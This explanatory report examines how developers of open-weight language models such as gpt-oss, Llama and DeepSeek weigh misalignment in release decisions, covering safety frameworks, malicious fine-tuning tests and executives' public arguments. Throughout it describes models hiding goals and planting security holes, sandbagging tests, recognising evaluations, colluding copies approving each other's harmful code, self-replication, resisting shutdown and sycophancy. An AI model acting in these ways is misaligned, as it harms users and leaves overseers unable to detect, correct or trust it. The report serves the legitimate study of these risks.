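# How developers treat misalignment when they decide to release open-weight models

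## How a release decision works and where misalignment could enter it

A large language model is, for practical purposes, its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to text. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and offer access through an app or a programming interface (API). Others, including OpenAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral, have published the weights of some or all of their models, so that anyone can download, run and modify them. Such models are usually called "open-weight". *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a set of recommendations from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, explains that this term is narrower than "open source" because most developers who publish weights do not release the training data or the training pipeline.

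Before releasing a model's weights, a developer has to judge whether the model is safe enough. Tse and colleagues name dual-use capability and unmonitored misuse as the major concerns, and both are about how people might use the model. The developer also has to consider the model itself, since training may have left it with aims or habits the developer did not intend, and someone may discover them only after the weights are public.

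### What a developer gives up

After OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, in April 2025, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI rolled the model back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this episode with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released that August and that users were downloading more than three million times a month. Nobody can roll back gpt-oss-120b, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company cannot revoke access to it either. The GPT-4o problem came from the model's own behaviour, not from a malicious user, and OpenAI could fix it because it controlled the service.

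Besides being unable to recall an open-weight model, its developer loses the ability to detect abuse, control who has access and improve safeguards as weaknesses appear, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). The developer can publish a corrected version, but the correction reaches only those who choose to install it. Meanwhile, other people keep modifying the original. Fine-tuning (further training on new data) can weaken a model's safety training even when the person doing it has harmless purposes and ordinary data, so the model that the developer tested soon has many variants that nobody has tested.

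Outsiders are more likely to find an unintended tendency in an open-weight model because they can examine its internal computations, which an API does not allow. AISI says that some of its own safety research depends on such access. However, the developer is much less likely to be able to correct the tendency in every copy of an open model. Developers can release a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once released, which is a reason to look for misalignment before release.

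### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between open and closed models affects how much a release changes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, measured on an index that combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate, listed in *Open-weight models*, was about three months.

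*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a more recent estimate, measuring an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched its score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the leading American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights were released in November, because the figure grows daily until a stronger open model appears. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, in which case the real lag is longer.

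Open-weight models seem to lag somewhat further behind closed ones on cyberattack skills. AISI put this lag at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry reached a similar figure for Epoch AI in October with Z.AI's GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models before comparable skills circulate without safeguards.

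That reasoning suits misuse but applies poorly to misalignment, because the lag compares what models can do. Two models with equal scores were trained differently and may have quite different tendencies, so three months of experience with Claude Fable 5.1, the closed model that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched, is little help in predicting how Kimi will behave.

### Misuse, misalignment, hidden goals and loss of control

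Misuse is when a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm, for example by downloading it, training away its refusals and having it write malware. Misalignment is a model's tendency to pursue aims or behave in ways that its developer did not intend. It need not involve scheming, and GPT-4o's flattery is a mild example.

A hidden goal is a misaligned aim that ordinary testing does not reveal. For example, a coding model might write sound programs in every test but insert a security hole whenever it works on software for one industry. Testers may have missed this because no test happened to involve that industry, or because the model recognised the tests and left the hole out.

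Developers' policies use "loss of control" to describe AI systems that people can no longer direct, contain or shut down. For example, an agent (a model that acts through software tools) might copy itself to servers its operators cannot reach and keep running after they switch off the original. This category only partly overlaps with misalignment. Flattering users is a form of misalignment that does not threaten anyone's control, and a person could cause a loss of control through misuse by deliberately releasing a self-copying agent. A chapter on loss of control in a developer's policy therefore does not prove that anyone examined the model for aims of its own.

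Expert agendas also leave a gap between open-weight risks and loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the two under separate headings, and an open-weight model with a hidden goal doesn't fit fully under either. The section on open-weight models focuses on misuse, with priorities that include tests for worst-case misuse, while the section on loss of control focuses on developers' use of AI to automate their own safety work.

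### Why a capability test cannot settle a question about propensity

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. The tester uses good prompts, tools and repeated attempts to draw out its best performance. A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice, so the tester must leave the choice to the model and observe what it does. A high score for finding software vulnerabilities doesn't show whether the model would exploit one unasked.

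Capability tests can support a conclusion about safety in one case, when they show that a model cannot carry out a harmful act at all. Its inclination to do so then hardly matters. But this argument covers only the acts tested, and it weakens as models improve. It also holds only if the model was trying, since a model that deliberately underperformed would get the same low score as one that lacked the ability.

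In malicious fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to be harmful before release, to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. This is the right experiment for misuse, because attackers will do the same. But it doesn't measure the tendencies of the model as released, because the extra training has deliberately overwritten them.

Propensity tests can also miss misbehaviour, partly because it may be too rare to appear in the sample. If testers give a model 1,000 independent opportunities to misbehave and see no misbehaviour, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3 in 1,000 (at that rate, the chance of a clean result is (1 − 0.003)^1000, or about 5%). A fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would escape the same test about nine times out of ten, but appear about a hundred times in every million conversations. If the developer hosts the model, it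 can see those cases and respond.

The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models are increasingly likely to identify certain tasks as evaluations and to behave differently in them, which is known as evaluation awareness. Running more tests does not solve this problem, because clean results from a model that recognises the tests are evidence only about how it behaves in tests.

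### The five steps of a release decision

Release procedures differ between developers, but most can be described as five steps, some of which a developer may repeat. Developers usually set the rules for these steps in a safety framework, a published policy on which severe risks they test for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold.

The first step is to choose which risks are in scope, and an omission here affects every later step. Tse and colleagues deliberately leave loss of control out of their risk identification because they see "no substantial evidence that open-weight release exacerbates" it compared with hosting the same model. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. The argument has some force, because a dangerous agent is also dangerous on a company's own servers. Yet their list of accident risks includes flaws that spread from one base model into many applications,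 among them an ability to game monitoring, and they observe that no developer can push a fix to every copy. A misaligned tendency is such a flaw. If the harm depends on how long a flaw stays in circulation after it is discovered, releasing the weights does make the harm worse, whether or not it makes the flaw more likely to arise.

Testing comes second. For open weights, Tse and colleagues want developers to examine the whole range of versions that others could make from the release, and they consider capability tests after adversarial fine-tuning necessary. Ordinary prompting gives only a lower bound on how badly a model can behave, while tampering with its weights gives a better estimate of the upper bound. They also ask developers to compare the model with existing models and tools to estimate marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what is already possible. This comparison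 helps in judging misuse, because an attacker gains little from a new model that is no better than those already available. It is much less useful for misalignment, because an older model's good behaviour does not make up for a new model's bad behaviour.

In the third step, the developer compares the results with a threshold. Tse and colleagues argue that the threshold should be lower for open weights than for a hosted model, because every kind of user gets access at once and the developer cannot exclude any of them. This part of their framework names misalignment as a possible source of threat, and the red lines they borrow from a companion document cover loss of control. But the four types of actor they consider when calibrating the threshold, from ordinary users to organisations with a developer's resources, are all human. A model could in principle cross a red line for a risk that the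 first step gave nobody a reason to investigate.

Fourth, the developer applies mitigations and, where necessary, tests again. Few mitigations remain effective after the weights are published, because users can switch off external filters and, as Tse and colleagues report, a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training. The most durable method is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues find that this works best for whole fields of technical knowledge but does not produce lasting safeguards for simpler propensities such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests. For a misaligned model, that largely leaves supervision during use, through monitors that read its written reasoning, restricted environments, or a person who approves its actions. Whoever runs the downloaded copy decides whether to use any of these.

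The last step is to decide and publish. Tse and colleagues sort models into a green zone, where full release may proceed, a yellow zone for restricted or staged release, and a red zone, where the developer suspends release. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, citing dual use as its reason. It first gave vetted security partners controlled access, then opened the model more widely through an API, and published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. A period of hosted use like this could also help detect misalignment, because the developer can observe the model doing real work, rather than tests it might recognise, and can still withdraw it.

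Developers normally publish a model card with the weights, which reports the model's training, tests and known limits. Some developers call a longer version a system card or preparedness report. Readers depend heavily on these documents because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there is no established mechanism for checking a developer's acceptance of risk before release.

### Four questions for the published record

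The following standard is this report's own, and no developer has agreed to it. It applies only to what developers publish, and they may do more than they publish.

1. Does the developer name misalignment as a risk apart from misuse? A reference to loss of control answers this only if it extends to what the model might do without a person directing it to cause harm.

2. Did the developer test the model's own behaviour and publish the result? Capability scores do not count, and neither does the rate at which a model refuses harmful requests, which measures resistance to misuse. An assurance that tests took place, with no result attached, leaves readers nothing to assess.

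3. Would the test work on a model that behaves differently when tested? No current method guarantees this. Monitors of a model's internal computations are not yet reliable, and a model can learn to write innocent-looking reasoning if its training rewards it for doing so. A developer can still report how often the model appeared to recognise a test and whether its behaviour changed when it did.

4. Can the result stop a release, and is the bar higher for weights than for a hosted model? A higher bar here means a lower tolerance: a finding that a developer could accept in a model it can withdraw may be unacceptable in one it cannot. The reasons that Tse and colleagues give for such a difference mostly concern attackers, but the GPT-4o rollback supplies one that needs no attacker at all.

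## The public arguments for open weights and what they say about unintended harm

Developers who publish weights have explained why in letters, interviews and launch posts, where they usually call the practice "open source". These texts show which harms chief executives think they need to address when arguing for openness. They are not safety assessments, and a chief executive who leaves a risk out of an interview may have staff who study it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has written the most about unintended harm, and his account of it has changed considerably in two years.

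### Meta's case, from 2024 to 2026

Zuckerberg published his letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* in July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which it called the first frontier-level open-source model. Much of the letter is about business. He writes that companies want to train models on their own data and run them where they like, and that Meta does not want to depend on a competitor's platform.

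In the part on safety, Zuckerberg divides harm into intentional harm, which is misuse, and unintentional harm, which an AI system causes even though the people running it did not intend it. His examples of unintentional harm range from bad health advice to models that replicate themselves or "hyper-optimize goals to the detriment of humanity". The category therefore includes misalignment as well as ordinary mistakes, and he says it covers most of the concerns people have about AI.

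Zuckerberg deals with unintended harm in a few sentences. He argues that open models should be significantly safer in this respect because they are more transparent and many people can scrutinise them, and that open-source software has been more secure for the same reason. The newsletter Transformer took this at the time as a claim that openness would prevent loss-of-control scenarios. Zuckerberg then discusses misuse at much greater length, distinguishing individual criminals from hostile states and arguing that large institutions with more computing power can keep small bad actors in check.

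A year later Zuckerberg was more cautious. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* (30 July 2025), he wrote that superintelligence (AI that surpasses human abilities) would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, read this as a sign that Meta might publish less. Zuckerberg did not name the concerns. He opened the statement by saying that Meta's AI systems had begun to improve themselves, so he may have been thinking of the models' own behaviour, but he could equally have meant misuse.

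Zuckerberg was far more explicit in Meta's manifesto of 10 August 2026, *The Future is for Everyone*, which accompanied the open weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer. The manifesto appeared days after a Meta model had hacked another company, as Chan and Ortutay (2026) noted in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. The marketing news site PPC Land counted 23 uses of the phrase "balance of power" in it. Zuckerberg also told Axios, in *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control* (2026), that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks others were raising.

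In the manifesto's discussion of existential risk, Zuckerberg asks how humanity will keep control of AI itself. He wants to avoid a single central superintelligence. He proposes that as many people and businesses as possible have agents that pursue their owners' goals, so that the agents check and compete with one another. He also wants several laboratories to train models with different values, so that the models can check each other. He thinks the most dangerous course would be for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

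He also redefines an aligned agent as one that shares its user's goals, within legal and safety limits. He thinks that no engineer could perfect one AI that is good for everybody, because people's values conflict. He argues that people will not adopt agents they distrust, so if billions of people come to use and scrutinise agents, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests".

Zuckerberg goes further on self-improving AI than in either earlier text. He writes that such a system is "by definition directing and advancing its own goals", and he doubts that anyone can rely on its benevolence. He says laboratories should monitor its goals and coordinate if they see signs of harmful behaviour. But he does not think it is inherently harmful for an AI to have its own goals, as long as the balance of power favours people. The manifesto treats a model's own goals as a serious subject only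 for systems that are improving themselves. Zuckerberg does not ask whether a model that Meta is about to release might already have such goals, or what Meta would do if it found them after release.

### Mistral, DeepSeek and OpenAI

Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, has denied that there is a risk. In May 2024, TIME asked him whether he might ever notice capabilities in a model that would make him withhold its weights. He said he would not in the foreseeable future, because Mistral's models "have predictable capabilities". He called a model a neutral tool, like the programming language C, which nobody banned although people can write malware in it. He wanted regulators to look at applications rather than the underlying technology. Mistral did keep some of its best models behind an API, but he presented this as a way to earn money.

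The comparison with C does not account for the possibility that a model has aims of its own. A C program does what its instructions specify, even if the programmer chose them badly, but nobody writes out a language model's responses in advance. Even if a model's capabilities were predictable, they would reveal little about its propensities. Mensch has shown little patience with the subject elsewhere. Fortune reported that he called the technology industry's fascination with AI surpassing humans "very religious". His business case, as The Decoder reported it, is that companies should control their own data and models because some AI laboratories use what they learn from customers to compete with those customers.

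Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, gives cultural and strategic reasons for openness. In a July 2024 interview, published in English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he said that secrecy protects a company only temporarily when technology is changing so quickly, and that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team. He said the company lost nothing by publishing, and that doing so earned it respect and gave its researchers a sense of accomplishment. He ruled out switching to closed models because he thought a strong technical ecosystem mattered more.

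A transcript of a four-hour meeting with investors, which may give a fuller account of his views, leaked in July 2026. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that Bloomberg had not verified the transcript, but that Liang had pledged in at least one investor meeting to keep developing open-source models. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* notes that the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), Liang's stated goal, never came up in the meeting. In the excerpts that The Low Down translated, Liang calls hallucination, a model's tendency to invent facts, a product problem that DeepSeek will fix but does not treat as a priority. He also wants each model to be useful first of all to DeepSeek itself, in building the next one.

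Investors had come to ask about revenue and chips, so the lack of discussion about danger is weak evidence about what DeepSeek does internally. But the plan gives a reason to care about misalignment, because when a model writes code and prepares data for its successor, its faults could carry over, and DeepSeek publishes the weights of both models.

OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), gives more familiar reasons. Open models help researchers and lower the cost for poorer countries and for organisations that cannot afford a hosted service or need more flexibility than it allows. OpenAI also wanted widely used open models to come from the United States. Most of the post's safety discussion is about attackers who might retrain the models. But OpenAI also explains that it did not train the models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write before answering, to look acceptable.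 It considers this critical for monitoring "misbehavior, deception and misuse", and hopes that other developers will build such monitors.

Deception by the model thus appears as a concern separate from misuse. OpenAI's is the only one of these texts that connects a model's own misbehaviour with the specific weights being released. The precaution makes misbehaviour easier to detect but does not show how much of it there is, and it works only if the people who download the model read or monitor its reasoning.

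### What public scrutiny can find, and when

Zuckerberg's 2024 argument depends on many people examining a model. They also have to be able to recognise a harmful tendency and find it before it does much damage, and somebody then has to be able to correct it.

Comparing open weights to open-source software makes a model's faults seem easier to find than they are. Source code is written for people to read, and a programmer who inspects it can point to the faulty line. Even so, the Heartbleed flaw, which exposed passwords and encryption keys on a large share of the world's web servers, sat in the public code of the OpenSSL library for two years before anyone reported it in 2014. A model's weights contain no faulty line to point to, so inspectors have to infer its tendencies by prompting it or by interpreting its internal computations with methods that are still immature.

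These methods can succeed. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the automated scoring used in training, and to conceal that it was doing so. They then had four teams investigate the model without being told its objective. The three teams with the weights and training data found it, while the team with only API access did not. This is good evidence for giving outsiders deeper access, but most developers of open-weight models do not publish their training data. The successful teams therefore had more to work with than someone who downloads Llama or gpt-oss, and they also knew there was something to find.

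A large number of users might make up for weak methods, especially when a fault is rare, but they would have to report their cases to one place. Suppose again that a fault appears about a hundred times in every million conversations, and that 1,000 organisations share those million conversations equally. About 905 of the organisations will not see the fault, 90 will see it once, and about five will see it more than once. Nearly every organisation that sees it will therefore have a single strange answer, which looks like an ordinary error. A company that hosts the model could compare all hundred cases without relying on users to report them.

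The manifesto's version of the argument, in which billions of users act as inspectors, has a further weakness. Users can judge whether an agent seems helpful, but some faults make it more appealing. OpenAI reported that people who tried the flattering version of GPT-4o in small pre-launch tests seemed to like it. A hidden goal would not put users off either, because they would not know about it. Zuckerberg also promises a private mode in which not even Meta can see what an agent does. That is good for privacy, but it prevents Meta from comparing many users' experiences, which no one else is in a position to do.

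Timing is a greater difficulty, because public inspection begins only once the developer can no longer withdraw the weights. If inspectors find a fault a month later, a company that has already customised the model must repeat that work on the corrected version. Zuckerberg's claim in the manifesto that users of open-source systems can "easily upgrade" fits software much better than a customised model.

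Supporters of openness can fairly reply that what researchers learn from current open models improves the tests for later models, including closed ones, and that a fault in a closed model may last longer because fewer people can look for it. This is a strong reason to give researchers access to weights, but it does not require a developer to publish them to everyone on the same day. Zhang Hongjiang, a former chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, said in a discussion that ChinaTalk published that open models are easier to verify and review, but also that any model should pass safety certification before release. Zuckerberg himself proposes that laboratories give the government unfinished versions of their models so that it can review them and secure critical systems early. Inspectors could use the same access to look for unintended tendencies. The remaining objection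 is that a developer or a government would then choose the inspectors, and it might not choose the most critical ones.

### Balance of power when every copy shares a flaw

Some groups that otherwise have little in common with Meta also support the balance-of-power argument. The campaign group Fight for the Future (2026) called Zuckerberg's manifesto self-serving and full of ridiculous claims, but agreed with him that open-source AI is vital to preventing a few oligarchs from controlling everything. Publishing weights clearly helps if the danger is that only one company or government has powerful AI.

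Zuckerberg extends the argument from people to AI systems. In one of his examples, a single person with superintelligent hacking skills could break into almost anything, but if everyone had those skills, defenders would use them to secure every system. He adds that defenders will have more computing power than criminals and so get more out of the same models. This is a reasonable argument about misuse, since attackers and defenders want different things and both can use the model for their own ends.

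The argument that defenders will have more computing power fails when the threat comes from the model itself. If a company has one agent write its software and a second check it, and each independently fails in one case in a hundred, both will fail in only one case in 10,000. But if the agents are copies of one model with the same hidden goal, the second may approve the harmful code the first was trying to insert, and the combined failure rate could be as high as one in a hundred. Adding more copies does not help, and neither does the defenders' additional computing power if it is spent on running the same model.

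Zuckerberg's best answer is his call for several laboratories whose models have different values. Checks between such models could work, and open weights make them easier because a company can run a Chinese, a French and an American model side by side. A popular hosted model also creates the same uniformity. Millions of people used the same GPT-4o, while users of an open model can at least modify their copies differently.

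How much protection this offers depends on how different the models are. Many supposedly separate products are fine-tuned versions of the same few open models, and they may keep whatever tendencies the fine-tuning did not change. Developers also train models on the output of other developers' models, a practice called distillation, which Zuckerberg's manifesto defends as an important principle of the open-source ecosystem. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) showed that distillation can pass on more than the developer intends. In one experiment, a model that had been given a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The effect appeared when the two models had the same or very similar starting weights, and generally not when they came from different families. This supports Zuckerberg's proposal as long as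 the models that check each other have separate origins, but it is a reason for caution about relying on two descendants of the same open model.

Zuckerberg's argument also has a gap that diversity cannot fill. He wants people to direct the significant majority of the world's AI towards their own goals, so that it outweighs any system pursuing goals of its own. An agent counts towards that majority only if it does what its owner wants. If a widely used model has a hidden goal, its owners will count its copies as part of the majority when they actually belong with the systems it is meant to outweigh. The balance of power therefore cannot replace a test for misalignment, because nobody can tell what the balance is without one.

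### Marginal risk and the model that already exists

Developers often argue that a release adds little risk because people can already obtain something similar. In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg suggests that any assessment should begin with whether a model enables more harm than a quick internet search. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with existing open models for the same purpose.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned the idea into a method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They were dissatisfied with studies that showed a model could help with something dangerous but did not ask whether a search engine could help just as much. Their framework has six steps:

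1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Establish which defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, compared with closed models and other existing technology.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

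When they applied these steps to earlier research on risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation, they found most of it too incomplete to establish the marginal risk. The method does not always favour release. They concluded that open image models had already added substantially to the harm from sexual images of real people made without their consent.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) adopted the same approach in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report President Biden had requested by executive order. The NTIA asked what risks and benefits open weights add compared with closed models and other technologies. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out for the future, and recommended that the government collect evidence and prepare to act on it. It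 also warned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to release another. The executive order covered dangers beyond misuse, since its definition of dual-use foundation models included those that could evade human control through deception.

Kapoor and colleagues designed their steps to assess the risk of misuse, where comparing a new model with existing ones makes sense. Suppose open model A can write working attacks on hospital software, and a developer is about to release model B, which is equally good at it. Criminals will use the best tool they can get, and they can already get A, so releasing B gives them almost nothing new.

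Now suppose that B also has a hidden goal that A lacks, and plants a security hole in one of every thousand programs it writes for hospitals. B is cheaper than A, so 4,000 programmers switch to it. If each of them writes five such programs a year, B will write 20,000 programs and plant 20 holes. A would have planted none. The added harm is

number of tasks that move from A to B × (B's rate of harm − A's rate of harm) = 20,000 × (0.001 − 0) = 20 holes a year.

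A's existence does not reduce this number. If anything, the similarity between the two models makes matters worse, because programmers can switch more easily when B does everything that A did.

This calculation is itself an estimate of marginal risk, as a defender of the framework could point out. A developer can name a hidden goal as the threat in the first step and then compare rates of harm instead of skills. The comparison could even favour release, because A may have faults of its own. If A planted holes twice as often as B, every programmer who switched to B would make hospitals safer. The only mistake is to conclude that "the release adds little risk" because "a similar model already exists", since similar skills don't imply similar behaviour.

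B would have the same goal if its developer hosted it, but publishing the weights still adds risk because the developer can withdraw only a hosted model once someone discovers the goal. If that takes three months, B will have planted about five holes either way. If the weights are public and 1,000 of the 4,000 programmers go on using the old copy for two more years, it will plant about ten more. Those ten are the marginal risk of publishing the weights instead of hosting the model. The developer cannot estimate them by comparing B's skills with A's, because the number depends on B's own rate of harm, which can be measured only by testing how B behaves.

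## Testing for misuse by malicious fine-tuning: OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI documented in detail how it decided to release gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. It published a model card and a research paper on its main safety test, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, published an account of its own review of that test. These documents thoroughly cover what an attacker could do with the models but contain much less about how the models behave when nobody is attacking.

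Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced in March that open-weight models were coming. In July the company postponed them indefinitely over security concerns, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*, and on 5 August it released them. The larger model has about 117 billion weights but runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, and the smaller one needs as little as 16 gigabytes of memory, so many people can run them privately. OpenAI called its report a model card instead of a system card because other people would build the systems around the models and decide for themselves how to keep those systems safe, including whether anyone monitors what the model does.

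### Where OpenAI's framework places misalignment

The scope of the tests came from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's safety framework, in its version of April 2025. The framework covers only severe harm, by which OpenAI means an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI measures three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm and calls them Tracked Categories:

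- Biological and chemical capability. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.
- Cybersecurity capability. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets.
- AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

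OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. A further threshold, "Critical", covers dangers of a new kind and requires safeguards during development.

Misalignment is not one of the categories OpenAI tracks. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It keeps a separate list of research categories for capabilities that do not meet these criteria, and several of these categories concern a model's own conduct. "Sandbagging" means performing significantly differently on a safety test than in real conditions. "Undermining safeguards" includes deceiving people, colluding with monitoring models, and planting vulnerabilities in safety code. "Autonomous replication and adaptation" covers a model that copies itself, acquires resources and resists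 shutdown, whether or not someone told it to.

By April 2025, OpenAI had defined both sandbagging and undermining safeguards as an "ability and propensity", so it had recognised that a capability score alone would not cover them. For research categories like these, OpenAI promises to develop threat models and better measurements and to share summaries where feasible, but it does not promise to test each model for them before release.

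OpenAI also addresses misalignment in the framework's chapter on safeguards, where it distinguishes between a malicious user who uses a model to cause severe harm and a misaligned model that causes the harm autonomously. For the misaligned model, it gives five claims, any of which could help show that the risk is acceptably low. The table lists each claim, an example of the evidence OpenAI suggests for it, and how publishing the weights would affect the claim.

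| Claim | Example of evidence | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot act autonomously | It fails tests of long tasks done without human direction | Holds until better tools or more training make the model more capable |
| Its values are aligned | Red-teamers who probe it find little deception or scheming | Holds only for copies that nobody has retrained |
| It follows instructions | In realistic use it does what users ask and does not, for example, try to escape a container | Holds only for copies that nobody has retrained |
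| People and monitors oversee it | Monitors catch an agent that testers have trained to misbehave | Depends on whoever runs the copy |
| The system restricts it | Testers cannot break the limits on internet access, credentials and files | Depends on whoever runs the copy |

A company that is unsure about a model's values can rely on oversight and restrictions if it hosts the model, but not if it publishes the weights. In that case, its argument for release has to rest on what the model is unable to do or what it tends to do. The framework would be a good basis for testing both, since OpenAI says red-teamers should look for deception and scheming.

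But OpenAI requires these safeguards only for models with High capability. Even at that level, the cybersecurity guidelines call for safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside OpenAI, but for external deployment they call for safeguards against misuse. OpenAI also says it will require a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has High capability in any tracked category and can carry out long attacks without human direction.

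This ordering makes sense for the harms the framework covers, because a model that is incapable of a devastating cyberattack will not carry one out, whatever its aims. But the definition of severe harm excludes most of what a misaligned model of ordinary ability might do, such as planting security holes in programs it writes or lying to users about whether it finished a task. OpenAI says its wider safety work covers harms below the threshold, so any tests for them would appear elsewhere in a model's card.

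OpenAI's framework sets no lower threshold for open weights, but OpenAI treats releasing weights as a change in deployment that can require a new assessment. If the weights will be public, the company says its testers should fine-tune the model to approximate what "threat actors attempting to misuse the model" could get out of it.

### How OpenAI built the most dangerous version it could

Developers of earlier open-weight models, including Google with Gemma and Meta with Llama 3, estimated possible harm from how often the model refused unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) pointed out that this measures only the model as released, which a determined attacker will modify. The OpenAI team therefore acted as the attacker and trained gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as they could make it.

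OpenAI chose to imitate an attacker with technical expertise, strong infrastructure for training models, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars. This attacker can do a lot of additional training but could not create a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The assumption is demanding, since few criminals have such means, and OpenAI also used its own best training methods, which nobody outside the company has.

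The main method was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. OpenAI had put gpt-oss through extensive safety training. To remove its refusals, Wallace and colleagues added one stage of training that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on such requests fell to nearly zero, and with a little tuning it kept its scores on general benchmarks.

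For biology, the team continued the reinforcement learning and gave the model a web browser, because OpenAI had earlier found that browsing substantially improves scores on tests of biological risk. They combined public biology datasets with internal ones, some of which OpenAI had created with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. So the team had o3, one of OpenAI's hosted models, insert errors into procedures from the internet, and then trained gpt-oss to find them.

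For cybersecurity, the team trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, exercises in which a hacker breaks into a program or deciphers a message to recover a hidden string of text. The model worked in a terminal with standard hacking tools and could browse the web, except for sites that contained solutions. The team kept the professional-level challenges out of training to use as the final test.

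To interpret the results, OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with closed models, mainly o3. For the biology tests, it used a version of o3 that did not refuse. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the High threshold in all three tracked categories, so a model weaker than o3 should be below it too.

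### What the attack version could do

Fine-tuning made a considerable difference in biology. On long questions about how to create a biological threat, the released gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored higher than experts, who got roughly 20%. All the models did better than most experts on multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge.

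The model did worse when it had to diagnose a failed experiment. On ProtocolQA, where the model reads a flawed procedure and its result and explains how to fix it, OpenAI found that every model scored below the median expert's 42%. On TroubleshootingBench, a new test made from procedures that scientists had used but never put online, every model scored below 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Wallace and colleagues, using a near-final version of gpt-oss, report that the fine-tuned model was one point ahead of o3 on one biology test and behind it on the others. In the card, which uses the final version, o3 is ahead on that test too.

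The cyber training raised scores on the professional challenges only slightly, by less than the margin of error, and left them three percentage points below o3's. No model completed an attack unaided in any of five simulated networks, where it had to plan and carry out the entire attack. The fine-tuned model failed mostly for general reasons: it misjudged how long commands would take, gave up on promising approaches and struggled with its tools. It did not try to browse in 74% of attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimate that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges, which might be practical for someone searching code in private but would probably deter an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed on a live system.

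These figures have some bearing on misalignment, although OpenAI did not collect them for that purpose. If a model cannot complete an attack on a small simulated network even after training to make it a better hacker, the released version is very unlikely to complete one in pursuit of its own aims. This is good evidence for the first claim in the table, that the model lacks the autonomous capability for severe harm.

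A low score after malicious fine-tuning is also less likely to reflect deliberate underperformance than a low score from ordinary prompting. The training rewards success on the dangerous tasks, so it should weaken any tendency to hold back. It might not remove that tendency completely, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only successes that the model produces at least occasionally.

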